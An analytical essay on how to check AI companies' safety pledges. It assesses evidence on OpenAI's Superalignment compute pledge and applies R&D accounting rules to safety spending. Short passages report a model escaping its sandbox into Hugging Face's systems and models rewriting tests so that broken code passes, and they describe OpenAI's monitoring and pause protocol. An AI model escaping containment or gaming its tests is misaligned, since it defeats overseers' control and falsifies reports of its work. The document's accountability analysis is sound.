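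- Even the upper limit falls short, after a generous allowance for people and work that outsiders can't see.
- The evidence comes from the period that the pledge covers. A team that was too small in March may have grown by December.

Compute pledges rarely meet the first condition. If OpenAI had 15 safety researchers, 20,000 H100-equivalents would come to about 1,300 per researcher, and if it had 200, to 100 per researcher. The most generous reading of its pledge, a fifth of its capacity at the end of 2025, would have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents, or more than 23,000 for each of 15 researchers. That figure is grounds for suspicion, but to show that the pledge was broken, a checker would need to know the most compute that one researcher can use, and there may be no clear limit for a researcher whose AI agents start hundreds of experiments overnight.

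## Judging a pledge from leaks, departures and official filings

Almost everything the public knows about whether OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge comes from current and former staff, most of them anonymous.

### What insiders told reporters

Kahn published his account in May 2024, within days of the Superalignment team's closure. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that its quarterly compute budget was far below the promised 20%, and that leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra "flex" compute between budget rounds. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped decide on the requests.

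The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, voted with other OpenAI board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. But all said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

In April 2026 a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more exact figure. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at 1 to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The article also reports that Jan Leike, the team's other co-leader, complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Zvi Mowshowitz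 quotes the relevant passages in his newsletter post *OpenAI #16*.

Four people gave the 1 to 2% figure, but in the quoted passages only one person describes the old chips. Summaries can easily lose that distinction. For example, Tech Brew reported that the team got 1 to 2% "on the oldest hardware", which sounds as if every source had said that all the chips were old.

OpenAI has responded to parts of this, but in the responses described here it did not deny that the team got 1 to 2%. It gave Kahn no comment. After Leike criticised the company in public, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and described an approach to safety that relied more on testing models under development. Two months later, in a letter to the senators, Kwon defended the pledge only in its wider form, as a promise about safety work across the company. The New Yorker said the researchers believed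 OpenAI was reserving better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputed in 2026.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon came closer to a rebuttal. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, roon wrote that the alignment team still existed and was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". Roon is on that team and should know. But the post describes 2026, and the team could still have had few chips in 2023. Roon also gave no number. If most of a company's chips serve customers and train products, its best-supplied research team might still have only 2% of the total.

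### What people who left could see

Leike explained under his own name why he resigned. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He was in a good position to know what the team received, but he gave no figure, and a team could sometimes struggle for compute whether it had 2% of the company's total or 15%.

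Kokotajlo said OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 during 2024, which is fairly easy to check. Goldman names eight of those who left, besides Leike and Sutskever. Their reasons for leaving are harder to establish. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up", but he couldn't speak for all of them and only suspected they shared his view that OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI. He had worked on governance rather than on the Superalignment team, and had left in April, before many of the departures he described.

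Even an accurate count of departures is weak evidence about compute. If 14 of 30 researchers leave and the team's compute budget stays the same, each remaining researcher has nearly twice as many chips as before. The departures do make it less likely that OpenAI was quietly building up the same research elsewhere, since it would have needed people to do it.

Not every resignation is a protest, either. When asked under oath in October 2025 about his departure, Sutskever said that he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had announced that he was leaving in the same week as Leike, so an outsider might have assumed that both left over compute.

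### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Sutskever gave that answer in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of violating its charitable mission. When the case came to trial in 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Some witnesses still discussed safety work. Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2026). Rosie Campbell, formerly of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, said the company had become more focused on products. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* reports that she left in 2024, after OpenAI disbanded her team too.

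The press doesn't seem to have reported any figure from the trial for the Superalignment team's compute, though the exhibits may contain one. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The dispute was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge.

The table separates what these four people could observe from what they concluded.

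| Person | What they could observe | What they inferred or judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leike | His team was sometimes short of compute | OpenAI put products ahead of safety |
| Kokotajlo | Which colleagues had left | They had given up, probably because OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI |
| Sutskever | The team's research, until November 2023 | It was the most important work for the long term |
| Campbell | What colleagues talked about, and the closure of her team | OpenAI had become more focused on products |

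Only Leike's observation is about compute. The others support the view that the company was losing interest in long-term safety research. A company could move towards products and still give one team a fifth of its chips, but someone who already holds that view will find it easy to believe that the company broke its pledge.

### What OpenAI's tax filings show

OpenAI's tax form shows a smaller change than Mowshowitz's summary of the New Yorker's findings suggests. Mowshowitz writes that the form no longer includes safety under OpenAI's "most significant activities", which seems to fit the same pattern because it sounds as if OpenAI had removed safety from a list of things it does.

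American charities file a public tax return each year, which includes a field for the organisation's "mission or most significant activities". The tax authority can use the answer to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption, as Willison (2026) explains in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 return, OpenAI shortened the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and no longer mentioned safety or financial return.

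OpenAI still discusses safety on the next page of the 2024 form, where it describes its activities. It mentions grants for alignment and safety research, a new Safety and Security Committee, and a method of training models on written safety rules. The phrase "safely benefits humanity" also remains on that page.

The new mission statement is very weak evidence about the pledge. Altman signed the form containing it in November 2025, a year and a half after OpenAI closed the team, and a company can rewrite its mission without reallocating any chips. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, was the first to notice the change and found it worrying, according to Fortune (2026). Charities use these forms to tell the public what they stand for (Claims Journal, 2026), so the new wording is some evidence of how OpenAI's leaders want people to see the company.

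The figures on the form can't show how much compute safety teams got either, because they cover only the nonprofit, not the business it controlled. In 2024 the nonprofit had one employee and spent $7.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, more than 600 times as much.

The form would be much more useful for checking a pledge of money. The nonprofit paid $7.6 million in grants in 2024, up from $2.6 million in 2023, and its officers report such figures under penalty of perjury. A separate schedule covers grants of more than $5,000 to American organisations, so a checker could look for safety groups among the recipients. The description in the 2023 form also refers to "over $15M of financial support", but that includes both cash and credits for using OpenAI's models.

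### How much weight to give an insider

A checker should first find out what a source could see. Someone who saw the quarterly budget can give a team's share of compute, but someone who only heard colleagues complain can confirm only the complaints. Kahn describes his sources as familiar with the team's work, which could describe either kind of source, and even team members may not know the company's total compute.

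The number of independent sources also matters. Kahn's half dozen and the New Yorker's four could be ten different people, or the same four could be in both groups. Several of them might have taken their figures from one spreadsheet. Sutskever's deposition shows how one source can look like many. Before the board fired Altman, Sutskever sent its independent members a 52-page memo with screenshots to support his complaints. He testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and that he hadn't checked her accounts with several of the people they involved. In hindsight, he said, secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began, which is mildly reassuring because people repeating a single story would probably have agreed on that.

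Insiders can have motives both to exaggerate and to keep quiet. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool", and people who stayed at OpenAI because of it had reason to feel cheated. But many of them also had jobs or shares to lose. Sutskever, who now runs a competing company, testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left. A shareholder who accuses the company of breaking its word risks some of his own money. Current employees such as roon have an incentive to defend the company, and a checker should allow for that too.

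Satisfied staff seldom leak, and anyone on the Superalignment team who thought it had enough chips had little reason to call a reporter. This distorts leaked opinions more than leaked figures, because a budget is the same whoever reveals it. It also makes the refused requests hard to interpret, since most research teams want more chips than they get and Kahn doesn't report how often OpenAI refused other teams. If OpenAI refused nearly everyone's flex requests, we can learn little from the refusals about its attitude to safety.

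A precise claim is more useful than a vague one. If a team received 8% of the compute, it would be true that its share was "never close to 20%" but false that it was "1 to 2%". A precise claim is also riskier to invent, because a single document could disprove it.

Finally, a checker should compare the company's denial with the claim word for word. OpenAI's denial about better hardware doesn't address the claim about the team's share, and neither does a statement about safety work across the company. A company that had given the team 20% would have had a strong reason to say so, but silence is only weak evidence that it didn't, because companies also decline to comment when their lawyers advise it or when they want to keep their total compute secret.

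### An example with four sources

Suppose a checker thinks a safety team is equally likely to have received its promised compute or far less. Suppose also that an insider would report a large shortfall 60% of the time if there was one, and 15% of the time if there wasn't, because of a grudge or a misunderstanding. One report then multiplies the odds of a shortfall by 60/15 = 4, from even to 4 to 1. The effect of four reports depends on where the sources got their information.

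| The four sources | Odds of a shortfall | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four saw the budget themselves | 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Two saw it and told the other two | 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One saw it and told the other three | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The table assumes that the reporter chose the four without knowing what they would say. If the reporter searched a team of 25 for critics, that would weaken the evidence much more. On average, about four of the 25 would report a shortfall even if there wasn't one (15% of 25 is 3.75). The reporter would have a 53% chance of finding at least four such people if there was no shortfall, and would be almost certain to find them if there was. Finding four would then raise the probability of a shortfall only from 50% to 65%, even if they had all formed their views independently. Reporters could help a lot by telling readers how many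 people they had asked and how many disagreed.

In OpenAI's case, the chance of a false report is probably below 15%. Team members might mistake 15% of the compute for 20%, but they would hardly mistake 2% for 20%. Leike's on-the-record complaint and Murati's reported reply also support the report. It therefore seems very likely that the Superalignment team got far less than 20% of OpenAI's compute.

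### Which readings of the pledge survive

The New Yorker's sources gave the team's compute as a share of the company's total, but OpenAI had promised a share of what it had secured by July 2023. That was a smaller amount, unless it included future deliveries. If the company's capacity was already quadrupling every year, it had grown about 3.2-fold by the time OpenAI closed the team ten months later, so 2% of the company's compute was then about 6% of the July 2023 total. The average over those ten months was just under 4% of the July 2023 total. These figures would be two thirds lower if the sources were counting chips and the team's older chips did a third as much work as the company's average chip.

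The evidence therefore contradicts any reading of the pledge in which the team should have had a fifth of the compute from the start, whether or not that fifth grew with the company. It counts less strongly against "5% a year for four years", because the team's share was just under 4%, close enough to 5% that a different growth rate could change the conclusion. Kahn's sources alone can't rule out the 5% reading, since a team with 5% would also never have come close to 20%.

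The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2% is consistent with reading the pledge as leaving most of the compute for the fourth year. But OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so it can no longer deliver the rest to that team. Murati's reported reply also fits this reading poorly, because she could have told Leike to wait if OpenAI had been planning to deliver the compute later.

So if the pledge was to the Superalignment team, OpenAI almost certainly broke it. If it was for superintelligence alignment by any team, which is the more natural reading, the leaks settle much less, because the sources described one team in its first year:

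- **A fifth of each year's compute:** It is hard to believe that OpenAI's alignment researchers used the 350,000 or so H100-equivalents that this would have meant by the end of 2025, but no leak has ruled it out.
- **A fifth of the original chips, running all four years:** OpenAI probably fell short in the first year, unless other teams were doing far more alignment research than Superalignment. By the end of 2025, only about 1.2% of its capacity would have been enough.
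- **One year's work from those chips, at any time before July 2027:** With 1% of its capacity at the end of 2025, OpenAI could do this in about 14 months. If roon is right about the alignment team's compute, OpenAI may already have done it.

The fourth year of OpenAI's pledge began in July 2026. According to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), the company paused frontier training in August and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. If a large share of those resources went to alignment research, that could help OpenAI keep the less demanding versions of its pledge, but monitoring wouldn't count towards a pledge of research on superintelligence.

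People also disagree about whether OpenAI's current alignment research is the kind it promised. According to roon, the team looks for deceptive behaviour and supervises models' reasoning, and this is about as relevant to existential safety as the original team's work. Mowshowitz considers most of it "mundane alignment", which improves current and near-future models and might or might not help with superintelligent ones. Under Kwon's wider wording, this dispute wouldn't matter, and OpenAI could count much work that the leaks don't cover.

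OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets since July 2023 would show how much it allocated to Superalignment and to later alignment teams. Job logs would show how much those teams used and on which chips. To calculate that as a share, a checker would also need OpenAI's chip inventory and cloud contracts from July 2023. A memo from that month explaining what the 20% meant would be more useful than any of these records, but if Kahn's source is right that OpenAI never set clear metrics, such a memo may not exist.

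## Separating additional safety spending from what business and law require

A company can report its safety spending accurately and still have changed nothing because of its pledge. Additionality is the part of the reported spending that would not have happened otherwise:

> additional spending = reported spending − what the company would have spent anyway

A checker can find what a company spent on safety in its records, but nobody can observe what it would have spent without the pledge. Even its executives can only look up what they planned before the pledge, and plans change when a competitor releases a product or a model misbehaves.

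What a company would have spent "otherwise" can mean what it would have spent without the pledge, or without any concern for safety. Suppose a company's founders worry about AI and would have spent $80 million on alignment research, but after making a pledge they spend $100 million. The pledge added $20 million, which is the right figure for judging the pledge. But if a company that cared only about profit would have spent nothing, the founders' concern for safety accounts for the whole $100 million, which is the right figure for judging the company's priorities.

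### Why a company would pay anyway

OpenAI has begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as handling customer support, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. If a developer handles 10 million support requests at $1 per success, raising the success rate from 80% to 85% earns it another $500,000. That gain would justify spending $300,000 on research that stops the model from inventing refund policies, and the developer could report this as research on honesty.

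Misuse is also bad for business. If criminals use a model to break into a bank, the bank may sue the developer, and the developer may lose customers.

Laws in Europe and several American states require developers to do some safety work whether or not they have pledged it. METR (2025) publishes a template for a company's safety framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR says the template isn't what it would recommend if there were no regulation. A company that followed the template would be doing much of the work because of the law.

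Safety methods can also improve the product. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was training its models not to exploit weaknesses in the tests that grade them. A model that rewrites a test so that its broken code passes is a worrying sign for anyone who hopes to control much smarter systems, and it is also useless to a programmer who needs working code.

These reasons apply much more to some kinds of safety work than to others:

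- **Preference training** is mostly not additional, since the product depends on it. The exception is training a model to refuse requests that customers would happily pay for.
- **Misuse filters** are partly additional. A company worried about lawsuits might buy a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests. If it instead buys one that costs twice as much and stops 97%, the second half of the cost may be additional.
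- **Security** is similar. Any company would protect its models from competitors, but keeping out foreign governments costs far more. That American companies are still far from able to do so suggests that business reasons alone haven't paid for it.
- **Long-term alignment research** is probably the most additional, because nobody is yet buying a method for controlling superintelligent AI. Even so, it can help a company recruit. Leike called OpenAI's pledge an effective retention tool, and a company might fund the research partly to keep good engineers.

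### OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models is hard to place on this scale. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes the system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

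OpenAI's estimate of 20% overhead means that for every 100 GPU-hours of monitored inference, the monitors use about 20 more, or a sixth of the total 120. For models at least as capable as one called Sol, the monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use. For the more capable Astra, it covers all inference with tools. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly stated what the 20% is a percentage of, but then described it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster", which would be a much larger commitment at any cluster that also does other work.

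OpenAI gave two main reasons for the change. In July, models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company, as The Next Web reported. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Fortune (2026) likewise links the pause in training to the attack and links further security restrictions to Astra's abilities.

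OpenAI was already monitoring internal coding agents and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and it doesn't say how much compute that took. Suppose it already monitored 40 of every 100 GPU-hours it monitors now, using 10% as much compute as the work being monitored. The old system would have used 4 GPU-hours and the new one uses 20, so the increase is 16 GPU-hours.

There is a decent case for counting OpenAI's monitoring towards a research pledge. It checks for models that try to defeat their safeguards, which is much of what alignment researchers worry about. It also uses chips that could have been used to train better models, and OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the cost, according to The Next Web.

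OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes what the company's monitors have found in internal traffic and how the company tests those monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

The case against counting the monitor toward the pledge is stronger if the pledge was for research, because running a monitor is an operating cost. Like the cost of misuse classifiers, it grows with the activity being monitored, so OpenAI could get closer to a safety quota by doing more reinforcement learning. In Dean and Larsen's two breakdowns, the classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as customers do, so their share of compute is 4% in one and 11% in the other, where customers get more chips.

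As with misuse classifiers, research on better monitors should probably count as safety spending, and routinely running them shouldn't. Whether the monitoring is additional is a separate question. A company whose models have just broken into another company has strong business reasons to watch them more closely. But OpenAI says its wider security changes have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that cared only about the next release might have done less.

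### Three baselines

A baseline is an estimate of what the company would have spent anyway. The simplest baseline extends the company's earlier trend. If safety spending had been growing by 40% a year, the checker assumes it would have grown by another 40% and counts anything above that as additional. Governments that give tax credits for increases in research spending have to choose a similar baseline.

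The trend before a pledge is most useful for judging what the pledge changed, but it can't separate the pledge's effect from that of anything else that happened at the same time. OpenAI's monitoring looks additional compared with its trend before July 2026, even if the Hugging Face breach would have forced any company to do the same. A company can also hold back safety spending for a year before its pledge to make the later increase look bigger.

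Another option is to compare the company with similar ones that made no pledge. This accounts for events that affect the whole industry, but there are only a few frontier developers and they watch each other closely. On 19 August, The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that by 25 September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. By this comparison, OpenAI's slowdown would have looked additional in August but not five weeks later.

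The comparison can also hide a pledge's success. If competitors match one company's pledge because they would be embarrassed not to, the pledge has achieved more than the company promised, but the difference between the companies is zero. Anthropic says it would expect its published measurements, including its compute allocation, to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. A baseline taken from Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute could therefore go out of date quickly.

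A checker can estimate whether each safety project would pay for itself. Suppose a monitoring system costs $50 million a year and a serious breach would cost the company $1 billion. If monitoring lowers the yearly chance of a breach by 10 percentage points, it saves an average of $100 million a year, and a company interested only in profit would buy it. If it lowers the chance by 2 points, it saves only $20 million, and the company would need some other reason to buy it. Nobody knows these probabilities well, and the company, which has the best information about them, also has a stake in the answer.

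This test is best for judging a company's priorities, because it compares the company with one that cares only about profit. But it needs project budgets, which may not exist. Anthropic's registration statement, as quoted by Gan, says the company plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

The best evidence for any baseline is a budget that the company approved before it considered making a pledge. Someone still has to confirm that the budget is genuine, and internal auditors would be well placed to do so. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of the twelve companies it assessed a score of zero for involving internal auditors.

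### A budget of 100

Suppose a company with a total budget of $1,000 million reports spending $100 million on safety in the first year of its pledge. We happen to know the truth about the $100 million:

- $45 million was needed to sell the product.
- $25 million was required by law.
- $10 million was existing work under a new label.
- $20 million was additional.

A checker who doesn't know this can quite easily find the relabelled $10 million, because the company paid for the same work the year before. The rest depends on the baseline. In the previous year, the company spent $50 million of its $500 million budget on safety, not counting the relabelled work.

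| Baseline | Spent anyway, including the relabelled 10 ($ million) | Additional ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's safety spending | 60 | 40 |
| Last year's safety spending, growing by its usual 40% | 80 | 20 |
| Last year's safety spending, doubling with the total budget | 110 | −10 |
| Similar companies, which spend 6% of their budgets on safety | 70 | 30 |
| The same companies after an industry-wide scare, at 8.5% | 95 | 5 |
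| Project test, if the company says 15 of the 45 would not pay for itself | 65 | 35 |
| Project test, if a critic says 12 of the additional 20 would pay for itself | 92 | 8 |

If the company had promised $25 million of additional spending, it would have kept the promise under three of these baselines and broken it under four. The negative figure means safety spending grew more slowly than the company. Without the relabelled work, safety's share of the budget fell from 10% to 9%, even though the pledge added $20 million.

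The 40% growth rate gives the right answer here only because I chose numbers that make business and legal needs grow by 40%, from $50 million to $70 million.

A real checker could not confirm that the usual growth rate still applied, so it is better to publish the range, with the baseline behind each figure, than to pick one figure.

### Where extra safety compute comes from

If a company gets additional safety compute from chips that would otherwise serve customers, its capabilities research continues on schedule. Taking the chips from capabilities research would also make its models improve more slowly. Two companies could therefore keep the same pledge with quite different effects on risk.

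Gan compares the two sources in a model of a single developer over the 18 months between an AI that can automate coding and one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A regulator can change these shares to reduce the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months or reduce service to customers by more than a fixed amount, which in the main case is 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months.

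The danger in any month depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving, and how much safety researchers have learned:

> danger = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having such a capable model around for a month, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is safety knowledge. Raising S by about 0.69 halves all later danger. Slower capabilities research gives S more time to grow before each new level, but also adds months of exposure to h at each level.

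With Gan's numbers, the extra time for learning matters more than the longer exposure. A unit of compute moved to safety from capabilities research reduces danger by 25% more than a unit moved from customers. But it also delays the end of the 18 months, when the developer could turn its research chips over to customers. Which source is cheaper therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could use:

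| Customers' share of compute afterwards | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if customers give up compute | The same, if capabilities research gives it up | Cheaper source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capabilities research |

The two sources cost the same when customers are left with a 63.5% share. In the main case, raising safety's share to 14.8% by taking from customers' share lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety research early lowers it to 51%, because early knowledge reduces all later danger and because customers lose less while the company has fewer chips.

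The answer changes if capabilities research starts with a larger share of compute, because losing a few chips then delays it less. If its share is above 64%, capabilities research should give up compute regardless of how many chips customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That would suggest taking the compute from capabilities research, but the 73% includes free users and Anthropic's internal use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%.

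The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Gan assumes that four times the service is worth twice as much. If it were worth only about 1.4 times as much, capabilities research should always give up some compute. If it were worth about 2.8 times as much, all of the compute should come from what is used to serve customers.

The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes the functions for danger instead of estimating them from data. Starting from 25% changes the level of risk but not which source is cheaper. The main case assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, that the developer's stock of chips grows at a fixed rate, and that a regulator can see and enforce the split. It represents a rival only through the 12-month limit on delay.

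The most important assumption for additionality is that the developer has no aims of its own. Gan sets its safety share at 5% and examines where more should come from, so the model can't predict how much a real company would have spent without a pledge.

### Does it matter why a company did the work?

A company's reason for adding a safeguard does not matter when the question is how well protected people are. A filter that stops someone from making a nerve agent is just as useful if the company installed it to avoid a lawsuit. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release should count every working safeguard, including those that the law requires.

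A company that promised to use 20% of its compute for safety has kept its word if it did so, even if it would have done the same without promising. The work has to be additional only if the company said it would be, as rich countries did when they promised "new and additional" climate finance. OpenAI came close to this in 2023 when it described Superalignment's work as additional to its existing safety work, so counting that existing work toward the pledge would break at least its spirit.

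Judging whether pledges work requires separating additional safety spending from what business and law require. If every company would have spent the same amount anyway, a government that accepted pledges instead of passing a law got no additional safety spending in return. The distinction also helps predict what a company will cut when money is short. It will probably keep the filters its customers demand and the tests the law requires, so any cuts are likely to fall on long-term alignment research.

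Additionality also differs from good motives. If a company funds alignment research only because it fears bad publicity over a broken pledge, that research still wouldn't have existed without the pledge. A sincere company that would have funded the same research anyway deserves credit for its priorities, but its pledge produced no additional research.

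## What research and development accounting teaches about spending boundaries

Governments have faced a similar problem for more than half a century. They publish figures on how much companies spend on research and development, and many cut taxes for companies that do it. Their statisticians and tax inspectors have therefore had to decide where research ends and ordinary business begins, and they have seen how companies classify their spending when money depends on it.

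### What counts as research

Statisticians in many countries use the definition in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.) R&D is creative and systematic work that people do to increase the stock of knowledge and to find new applications for it. An activity has to meet five criteria, and failing one is enough to exclude it:

1. It is novel. The findings must be new to the company and not already in use in its industry, so copying a competitor's product doesn't count.
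2. It is creative. Processing data isn't R&D, but developing a new way to process data can be.
3. It is uncertain. At the start, nobody can say exactly what the result will be or how much time and money it will take.
4. It is systematic. Someone has planned it and given it a budget, and keeps records of the process and the outcome.
5. It is transferable or reproducible. The company can keep the results secret, but it has to record them so that its other researchers can use them. Failed experiments count too.

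Software has a stricter rule because so much of it is routine. A software project counts as research and development only if completing it depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve an uncertainty systematically. The advance can be small. Inventing an encryption technique counts, but using a standard one, routine debugging, and adding features with known methods don't.

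The OECD admits it can't say precisely where experimental development turns into routine development, and leaves the decision to "engineering judgement". In its example of a fighter aircraft, much of the work of combining the aircraft with an air defence system for the first time is R&D, but building a trial batch once the system works is not. If the trials reveal a problem that needs new development, that development counts as "feedback R&D".

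We can apply these criteria to the misuse detector that Zhang and colleagues developed at Anthropic, in which the model that answered a customer also assesses whether the conversation was harmful. The work was novel if no other company was already doing the same. It was creative because using the model's own assessment is an original way to detect misuse, which is a common task. Nobody could have known beforehand how much misuse it would catch. The researchers published the method, so others can reproduce it. Outsiders can't see whether the project had a plan and a budget, but Anthropic could easily show an auditor.

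Developing the detector was therefore probably R&D, but running it on customers' conversations every day isn't, even if the same researchers look after it. If development took 5,000 GPU-hours and a year of running it took 100,000, only the 5,000 would count as R&D. Adjusting how readily it raises an alert would be routine. If attackers learned to fool it and the team had to invent a countermeasure, that work would be feedback R&D.

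Several of the OECD's narrower rules also have obvious counterparts in safety work:

| OECD rule | What a similar rule would mean for safety work |
| --- | --- |
| Standard testing is not R&D, but devising new or much better tests is | Running an existing hacking test on each new model would not count, but building a harder test would |
| If a costly prototype also does ordinary work, only the extra cost of the experiment counts | Only the GPU-hours that an honesty experiment added to a training run would count |
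| Routine compliance with regulations is not R&D | Preparing a safety report that the law requires would not count |
| The first three phases of a drug trial count, but the fourth, after approval, counts only if it leads to a further advance | Tests before a model's release would count, but most monitoring afterwards would not |

The first and last rows give different answers for a standard test that a company runs just before releasing a model. For drugs, the OECD settled the question with a convention so that countries' figures would be comparable. AI developers would need a convention too, and agreeing on one probably matters more than which one they choose.

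The OECD's five criteria can't separate safety research from capabilities research. A scaling experiment that helps a company train a model that writes better code can meet all five. A checker has to ask first whether a project is research and then whether it is research on safety, and the criteria help only with the first question. If a company promised to protect its users rather than to do research, it doesn't matter whether the project is research.

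### People who do research part of the time

In its chapter on staff, the OECD recommends counting people in two ways. The headcount is the number of people who contributed to R&D, preferably as of a fixed date. The full-time equivalent is the hours they spent on R&D divided by the hours people conventionally work in the same period. Nobody can count as more than one full-time equivalent in a year, even with overtime. People who spend less than a tenth of their time on R&D, or about 20 working days a year, generally don't count.

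Suppose a company lists 20 people on its safety team. Ten work on safety research full-time, six spend half their time on it, and four only attend a weekly meeting, which takes 5% of their time. Without those four, the headcount is 16 and the full-time equivalent is 13. The OECD wants both figures because counting only people whose main job is research gives too low a number (10 here), while counting everyone who does any research gives too high a number.

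The OECD classifies people by the tasks they do, not by job title, education or seniority. This would suit AI companies, where many people share the title "member of technical staff". An accountant who works only for one research team counts as R&D support staff, but accountants in the general accounting department don't. Contractors count if they are fully part of the company's own research projects, although the OECD wants companies to list them separately from employees. The agency that supplies them must not count them again as its own researchers.

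The OECD also accepts estimates from companies that don't keep detailed records of staff time. Estimates do little harm in a survey, but tax inspectors need better evidence.

### The American research credit

Under section 41 of the US tax code, research has to pass four tests before a company can claim a tax credit for it:

- The costs are of a kind that the tax code treats as research spending.
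- The company is trying to discover information that is technological in nature.
- It intends to use that information in a new or improved product, process or piece of software.
- At least 80% of the research activities are part of a process of experimentation, in which people compare alternatives to resolve an uncertainty.

The law excludes routine quality-control testing, as well as research on a product already in commercial production. If a whole product fails the law's tests for the credit, the company can apply them to part of the product. A company that redesigns only the brakes of a truck may therefore get a credit for the brakes but not for the whole truck.

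Claimants must keep records detailed enough to show that their costs qualify. In practice, these include payroll data, project notes, test results and evidence of who worked on what. If the Internal Revenue Service examines a claim, the company has to prove that it was entitled to the credit.

The government doesn't want to pay for research that companies would have done anyway, so the credit is 20% of spending above a base amount. The base typically depends on how much a company spent on research in earlier years relative to its sales (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*). This base is a rough estimate of what the company would have spent without the credit, and it has the same weaknesses as any baseline drawn from the past.

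A base amount can also make relabelling more profitable. Suppose a company with a base of $60 million reports $80 million of research and gets a 20% credit on the $20 million above the base, or $4 million. If $10 million of the reported research is routine testing that the company used to call something else, relabelled work makes up only an eighth of the total but half of the increase, so it earns half of the credit.

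American law deals with this by requiring companies to use the same definition in the base years as in the year of the claim. If the company did a similar amount of testing in those years, counting it raises the base to $70 million, and the credit falls to $2 million. AI developers could easily adopt this rule. A developer that started counting its misuse classifiers as safety work would have to recalculate its earlier figures to include them, and readers could see how much of the growth came from the new definition.

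### How thresholds reveal relabelling

Chen and his co-authors based their study on an unusual feature of Chinese tax law. From 2008, a company that qualified for a programme called InnoCom paid 15% tax on its profits instead of the usual 25%. One requirement was to spend a minimum share of sales on R&D: 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. A large company that raised its R&D spending from 2.9% of sales to 3% could therefore cut its tax bill by two fifths.

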